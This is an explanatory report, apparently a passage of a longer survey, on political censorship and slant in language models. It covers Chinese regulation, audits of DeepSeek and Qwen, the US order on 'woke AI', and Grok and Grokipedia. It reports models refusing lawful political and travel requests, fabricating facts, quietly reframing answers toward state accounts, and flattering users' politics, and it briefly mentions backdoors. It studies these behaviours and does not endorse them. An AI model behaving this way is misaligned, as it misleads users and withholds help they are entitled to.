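| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |

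Only a few of these risks are plainly political, but they are broad. For example, almost any article criticizing the government could count as harming the national image.

A source can be a single website or a whole open dataset, and this difference could change what a model learns. Suppose that 6% of a Hong Kong newspaper's articles contain prohibited criticism. A developer who crawls the newspaper directly would have to reject all of its articles, including harmless ones such as football reports. If the same articles arrive in a large open dataset that is less than 5% prohibited overall, the dataset passes, and the developer has to filter out only the prohibited articles.

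Developers must filter all their training data. An assessor then inspects at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable. A company could meet this standard and still have a great deal of prohibited text in its corpus. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3's final mixture, which has 3.15 billion documents, 2% would be 63 million documents.

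An appendix, marked "for reference", describes the tools a company should build:

| Tool | Minimum size | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions for testing the safety of answers | 2,000 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly |

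At least 90% of the model's answers in the safety test must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the third row and at most 5% of those in the fourth. The questions in the fourth row must include some about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China.

Many of the standard's other requirements have little to do with politics. Developers must obey robots.txt, get people's consent before training on their personal information, and appoint someone to manage intellectual property. They must also check their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or unlearning, although neither method is reliable. Another rule, which could serve political or other purposes, requires developers who use foreign text to combine it "reasonably"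 with domestic text, but doesn't set a ratio. Foreign text includes anything from Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan.

Most of what is known about enforcement comes from the regulator, the CAC. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for crawling, and that the companies 360 and DeepInsight had improved their filters for political and pornographic content. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited models and focused strongly on answers to politically sensitive questions. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

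### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed posts about from social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and the topics of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Four of the models were Chinese, three from 2023 and one from 2025. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

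Differences in accuracy were smaller. The researchers counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. The Chinese models' rates of completely inaccurate responses ranged from about 8% for BaiChuan to 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. If BaiChuan's figure is a share of all its responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

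The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China described Wei that way. Others avoided the subject. One answer about internet censorship never mentioned the Great Firewall and described the government as managing the internet lawfully. The rest were fabricated. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

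A censor would have no reason to order that last answer. The model might have produced it because its training data contained little about Liu, and Pan and Xu accept that sparse training data can cause such errors. Yang and Roberts had similarly found that Baidu Baike contained little about many dissidents.

Newer Chinese models still refuse political requests more often when they concern China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In English, the models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but not in Chinese ones. Four American models also refused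 more often when the setting was China (23%, compared with 0% for the foreign democracy), which is consistent with the Oversight Board's test of protest flyers.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective and refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government.

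### Where the censorship sits

A model may fail to answer a question because its training data lacked the relevant text, because post-training made it withhold the answer, or because separate software blocks the reply. The Chinese standard calls for all three kinds of control, and each would leave different evidence. If the text was missing, removing the model's refusals won't recover the facts, as with the models trained without dual-use biology. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, describes filtering the training text as the most laborious of the three.

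Two comparisons by Pan and Xu are evidence against missing text as the main cause of the refusals. First, if the models had learned to refuse from censored Chinese text, they should have refused far less in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Second, the Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics, so their refusals weren't due to poor general ability.

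ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals. They also tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so their results can't distinguish a model's own behaviour from the effect of a filter around it.

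Filters outside the model block some responses. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's own service to ask DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Four requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing. These 12 failures, about 2% of the topics, are the clearest signs of such blocking.

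R1 also censors its answers when people run it on their own computers, without the company's filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 usually skips its written reasoning on such prompts and gives a patriotic statement, for example that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". Only 2.7% of the censored answers were outright refusals. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every answer on 66 of the topics.

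These audits report different levels of censorship in DeepSeek because they counted different things. *R1dacted* would count a patriotic statement about Taiwan as censored. Pan and Xu could miss it because they searched for phrases such as "I cannot", and Qiu and colleagues could miss it because they searched for answers that never mention the topic. Qiu and colleagues suggest that *R1dacted* found more censorship because it tested smaller "distilled" versions of R1. But *R1dacted* built its prompt collection with the full model, and the distilled versions censored at most 0.3% of the same prompts.

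The comparison with another DeepSeek model, V3, is the best evidence that post-training matters. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so both learned from the same pretraining text. Yet V3 censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts, which the researchers had chosen because R1 censored them. Choosing prompts this way exaggerates the difference between the models, but the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

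The full R1 also contains much of the information it leaves out of its answers. Without retraining the model, Naseh and colleagues got complete answers to about 98% of the prompts. Qiu and colleagues found that in 72 of their 646 cases, R1's written reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer used none of the topic's words.

They also gave R1's reasoning to V3, had V3 write an answer, and found that R1's own answers contained words such as "transparency" and "objective" less often than V3's. This result is weaker, since R1's answers also contained "comment", "suggestion" and "improve" less often, and V3 might have used those words because it mistook the reasoning for an essay to review.

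### Signals inside the models

Researchers have also looked for censorship in models' internal signals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by training a program to break down both models' signals into features, some shared and some found in only one model. One feature found only in Qwen controlled its agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it.

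The feature shows that the model can give a better answer, but not which stage of training taught it to withhold that answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the feature's origin. They found a similar one in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model from Qwen3-8B's base version, so the two features may have a common source. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which suggests that national bias can develop without a censorship law.

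Frank (2026) argues in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that post-training teaches a model how to respond when it recognises a sensitive subject, but leaves its knowledge intact. Results from GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, support this. The model gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 English questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. The Chinese questions were more provocative on average, so language may not be the only reason for the refusals.

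Frank's attempts to switch off the censorship are less convincing. In three models, removing the signal for sensitive subjects raised the number of accurate answers only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and one of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which isn't Chinese. In Qwen3-8B, most answers became wrong, with Pearl Harbor replacing Tiananmen. Frank concludes that Qwen's knowledge is entangled with its censorship. But Jiralerspong and Bricken got better answers from the same model by suppressing a narrower feature. Frank found the signal by comparing questions on sensitive subjects with questions on other subjects, so removing it may also have removed information about the subjects themselves.

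### Retraining a censored model

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship by retraining it. The company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and released the retrained model as R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues tested it with their 10,030 prompts and found no censored answers.

This success doesn't show where the facts came from, because the retraining could have taught R1 new facts as well as getting it to state ones it already knew. Retraining made the model willing to answer but apparently not better informed. When the researchers got uncensored answers from the original R1, GPT-4.1 judged them more accurate than R1 1776's in 58% of comparisons, and another OpenAI model, o3, did so in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

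*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes other attempts, in which researchers edited or removed the weights most closely associated with censorship. The edited models answered sensitive questions and largely kept their benchmark scores. The paper concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent, but also not a separate layer over a neutral model.

### State media and post-training together

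If post-training causes most of the refusals, state media can still affect the tone of the answers, as it does in American models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured the effects of language and origin separately. They tested nine downloadable models that accept images, mostly by asking for descriptions of pictures of sensitive subjects. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 21,708 responses advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject:

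| Models | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven made in China | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Two made elsewhere | 1.6% | 6.4% |

The team fitted these results with an equation in which language and origin act separately:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \gamma\,(\text{Chinese prompt}) + \delta\,(\text{Chinese model}) + \tau_{\text{task}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a slanted response, and each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The last term adjusts for the type of task. Chinese prompts multiplied the odds of a slanted response by 3.67. A model that gave slanted responses to 5% of English prompts would therefore give them to about 16% of Chinese prompts, wherever it was made.

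The effect appears in both Chinese and foreign models, so it probably has a common cause, and a likely one is the Chinese-language text that both learn from. That would fit the experiment in which state-scripted news made Llama more favourable to China's government. Chinese developers' own choices would then explain the remaining difference between the two rows of the table. The size of that difference is uncertain. Chinese models were 3.2 times as likely as foreign ones to slant a response according to Claude, but only 1.6 times according to GPT-5.5 and the human judges. With only two foreign models, the difference could also be due to chance.

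The same distinction may explain conflicting results for a distilled R1 model, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. In English, it censored only 0.29% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. In Chinese, human readers found propaganda in 78% of the answers Frank collected. DeepSeek's training examples may have included very few of R1's stock patriotic statements, while Qwen's earlier training had already given the model the government's tone in Chinese. The studies also defined censorship differently, so this explanation is only a possibility.

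*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the opposite language pattern when it tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English, and two other Chinese models did slightly worse in English. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, suspects that the companies deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. But ten questions are too few to support a claim about the companies' intentions, and the Chinese questions were in traditional characters, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese text.

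### From refusal to reframing

Newer Chinese models may refuse less because they have learned to give the government's version instead. Yang and colleagues compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that accept images:

| Model | Refused | Advanced the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

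Slanted responses in the study usually replaced a sensitive description with a harmless one. One described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. A reader unfamiliar with the subject would have no sign that anything was missing. Searching for typical phrases found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted responses.

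Frank found a similar change in Qwen's text models, though on only 16 Chinese questions. Refusals rose from one in Qwen2.5 to four in Qwen3, then fell to none in Qwen3.5. Gemini rated the remaining answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda), and the average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5. The older models were already close to the top of the scale, so the main change was in how often they refused.

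Both studies followed a single company, whose models also changed in size and design. The newer image models write about four times as much as the oldest one, so they have more chances to include a slanted phrase. Liu and colleagues found a related difference between languages in models from several companies. When responding to political requests, 23% of responses in Chinese withheld the requested help without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% of responses in English.

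The Chinese standard gives companies a reason to prefer reframing. A model fails the test if it refuses too many questions about China's history or political system, or if its answers too often harm the national image. It can meet both requirements by giving answers that follow the official account. None of these studies tested whether the standard caused the change, and most of the Qwen models came out before it took effect.

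### The cost to general ability

Adding political censorship to a model takes little data and has only a small effect on its benchmark scores. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. They then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan and on standard mathematics and science tests:

| Censored examples added | Taiwan answers censored | Mathematics | Science |
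|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not given | 84.6% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| 30 | 95.5% | 81.2% | 43.4% |

The researchers describe performance as largely unaffected. All the versions with censored examples scored 1.8 to 4.6 points lower in mathematics, but the drop didn't grow with the number of examples, so it may be due to chance. Because Qwen is a Chinese model, it may have learned to censor more readily than a foreign model would.

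The censorship also spread beyond Taiwan. As the researchers added more censored examples, the model more often censored answers on other Chinese subjects and skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. Commercial models may have similar problems. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

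## Political direction by other governments and by model owners

China's government tells AI companies what their models may output to the public. The US government has mostly used its power as a customer, and since July 2025 it has set political conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. An AI company's owner can change the political slant of its model's answers in an afternoon by rewriting the model's instructions, without needing a law or a contract.

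### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into them.

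The neutrality rule has a large exception for partisan judgments that the user asked for or can readily find out about. Vendors can comply by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A conservative or progressive model might therefore qualify, but only if its slant is disclosed.

According to the order, the government should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Its examples include an image model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and a model that told a user not to misgender anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a factual error, whatever one thinks of DEI, but the second is a moral judgment, for which a neutral answer is much harder to identify.

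The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) requires every vendor to give agencies an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card, which is a summary document that often describes the training process. Agencies can also ask about pretraining and post-training, system prompts, content filters, bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor that refuses to correct violations can lose the contract. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

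The guidance barely covers training data. According to the guidance, vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card, so a vendor could supply a model card and not describe the data. The optional questions about training concern steps that affect factual accuracy, and none is specifically about which text the developer filtered out.

### How agencies have applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains one of the stricter contract clauses, which says a model's default answers must not favour any party or ideology. Vendors must test for bias, using pairs of matching prompts where feasible, and fix at their own expense any problems the government finds, or the department can withhold payment. They must also give notice before changing training data sources in ways likely to affect neutrality, but only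 "to the extent known and disclosable", and a company that resells someone else's model may know nothing about its sources.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has softened its AI contract clause since the first draft. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma and let the government test models with benchmarks it need not disclose. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

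A day later, the Pentagon issued a memo that kept the neutrality principle. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo calls compliance mandatory and supplies template language that buyers can adapt to each purchase. A company selling the same model to two agencies may therefore face different tests. These documents show what agencies can demand, but not whether any agency has rejected a model for its politics.

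### Objections to the neutrality test

Many of the objections concern vagueness. The law firm Baker Botts warned that GSA's draft had no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, so officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as forbidden ideology. Checking whether a filter discards African American English more often than other text is one such test. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean when a military model assesses an adversary's intentions.

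Contractors also say they can't control models they didn't build. A trade coalition told GSA that such companies generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). By contrast, Hickok (2026) complains in Lawfare that the White House guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

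The order could also affect speech outside government. If a company sells the same model to agencies and the public, training it to pass a federal test also changes the answers the public gets. Before the order, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues warned in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) that rules enforcing neutrality are open to political abuse because nobody can define neutrality well. The danger is greatest when the test is secret, since a vendor then has to guess what officials dislike and may remove more than they would have asked for. But a company can decline federal contracts, and nothing in the order requires it to delete text from a corpus. The pressure on vendors will depend largely on how officials use their power to suspend a model.

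### Grok's instructions and Musk's plan to retrain it

In June 2025, Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, wrote on X that the company would use its model Grok to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. This plan goes further than quality filtering, which only selects among texts that other people wrote, because one company's model would both identify the errors and write the replacements. xAI doesn't publish Grok's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it carried out the plan.

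The documented changes to Grok were to its instructions and required no new training data. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July, the company added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed the instruction.

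*Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a later, more cautious prompt for Grok 4. The prompt lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". That phrase is close to the wording of the US order, under which a system prompt can serve as evidence of neutrality.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not significantly different from zero.

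Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, found that Grok's answers depend on the user's political identity. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, the user revealed this identity through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Timoneda calls the newer version significantly more conservative, yet also says that its average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would miss the change. The prompt-pair tests suggested in the US guidance might also miss it if they vary the question but not the user.

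OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user on abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. All of them went along with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so Gemma's and Claude's restraint on abortion reflects a policy, not an inability to agree. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell whether such behaviour comes from training, instructions or a filter.

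### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia is the nearest public counterpart to Musk's rewritten corpus. It is an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, and it opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For example, both report that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban, but Grokipedia's sentence also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

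A classifier estimated how strongly each sentence suggested that its author supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version read as more conservative for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. That looks like party bias, but for the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, ideology explains it better. If $d$ is a politician's position, from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the difference between the encyclopedias in November was roughly

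$$\text{shift to the right} = 0.067 + 0.227\,d$$

Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia shifts a conservative at 0.5 to the right by 0.18, barely shifts a Democrat at −0.3, and shifts a Democrat at −0.6 to the left by 0.07. It therefore exaggerates politicians' differences and also leans somewhat to the right of Wikipedia. It gave no detectable extra help to Republicans whose races Musk's political committee had funded.

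The classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's views at length, so some of the stretching may reflect description rather than side-taking. Koch and Posztos didn't examine whether any model has trained on Grokipedia. But AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its text already reaches users through retrieval. Because that text is public, it could also enter other developers' training data.

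### Gemini's images of people

An attempt to correct a bias can create an error. In February 2024, Google suspended the Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people after it drew America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people because users around the world might expect that when they asked for, say, someone walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

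The US order's example of altered Founding Fathers matches this case, though the order doesn't name Gemini. The order attributes the error to a model trained to put DEI above accuracy, whereas Google said it had pursued a reasonable aim without regard to context. Either way, the error came from a correction made after the web data was collected, so cleaner web data would not have prevented it.

### Do models share their makers' outlook?

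Buyl and colleagues looked for political differences across 19 models from eight countries without asking any model for its opinions. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. Each figure was labelled with the causes they supported or opposed, so the team could work out which causes a model favoured.

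American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive causes, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. Grok was therefore not an outlier among American models in 2024, although it later was in *PoliticsBench*.

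The study also covered models from Russia and the Gulf, including GigaChat, from the majority state-owned bank Sberbank, and Jais, from the Emirati company G42. Jais and a Saudi model, Silma, were at the conservative and nationalist end of the range. Teuken, a German model whose makers explicitly designed it to reflect European values, was at the opposite end. The results don't show whether the Russian or Gulf governments influenced how the models answered.

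The study also can't separate the effects of training data from those of post-training. A Russian company probably collects more Russian text than an American one and also hires Russian staff to judge the model's answers, and either could produce the same outlook. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Letting each model interpret its own descriptions adds more uncertainty, because two models might interpret the same paragraph differently.

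Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to separate the two by comparing base models with their finished versions. They gave seven pairs of small open models invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They measured preference in log-odds, $x$, which convert to a probability by

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

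For the four Chinese model families, prompted in English, the average results correspond to these chances of siding with China:

| Model family | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 46% | 95% |
| Baichuan 2 | 44% | 54% |
| GLM 4 | 19% | 48% |
| Yi 1.5 | 38% | 33% |

The three Western models moved against China. In all, six of the seven families shifted toward their maker's country or region, but with only seven families, this could have happened by chance (p = 0.125). Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM's "base" model may already have had some instruction training.

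The paper's title overstates its results. Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor was similar in that it came from the pretraining data but worked far more often after clean post-training. A national slant that appears after post-training could also come from the pretraining text. Qwen's jump is good evidence that post-training matters a great deal for that model, but the pretraining data may have contributed too.

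### What developers must disclose about training data

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the large public datasets used, the most heavily scraped web domains, and the measures taken to remove illegal content. California's AB 2013, also passed in 2024, requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why.

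Neither summary would reliably expose political filtering. Suppose a developer drops a small-town newspaper's articles criticising the council but keeps its report on the Mill Lane bridge. If the newspaper is large enough to be included in the EU summary, it will still appear there, because the summary lists the sites that supplied text, not the pages the developer rejected. In California, the developer would have to mention the filtering, but might be able to describe its purpose simply as "improving quality". An outsider could notice that a major site was missing, but the cause might be an opt-out or a paywall.

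Detecting the missing articles would require the text from before and after filtering, or at least the filter and a sample of what it removed. The Allen Institute's openness about Dolma 3 makes much of this possible, but few companies offer anything similar. GSA's final clause gives developers a small reason to do so, because it exempts fully open models, those with published training data and code, from some requirements about foreign control. The exemption doesn't cover models released only as weights.
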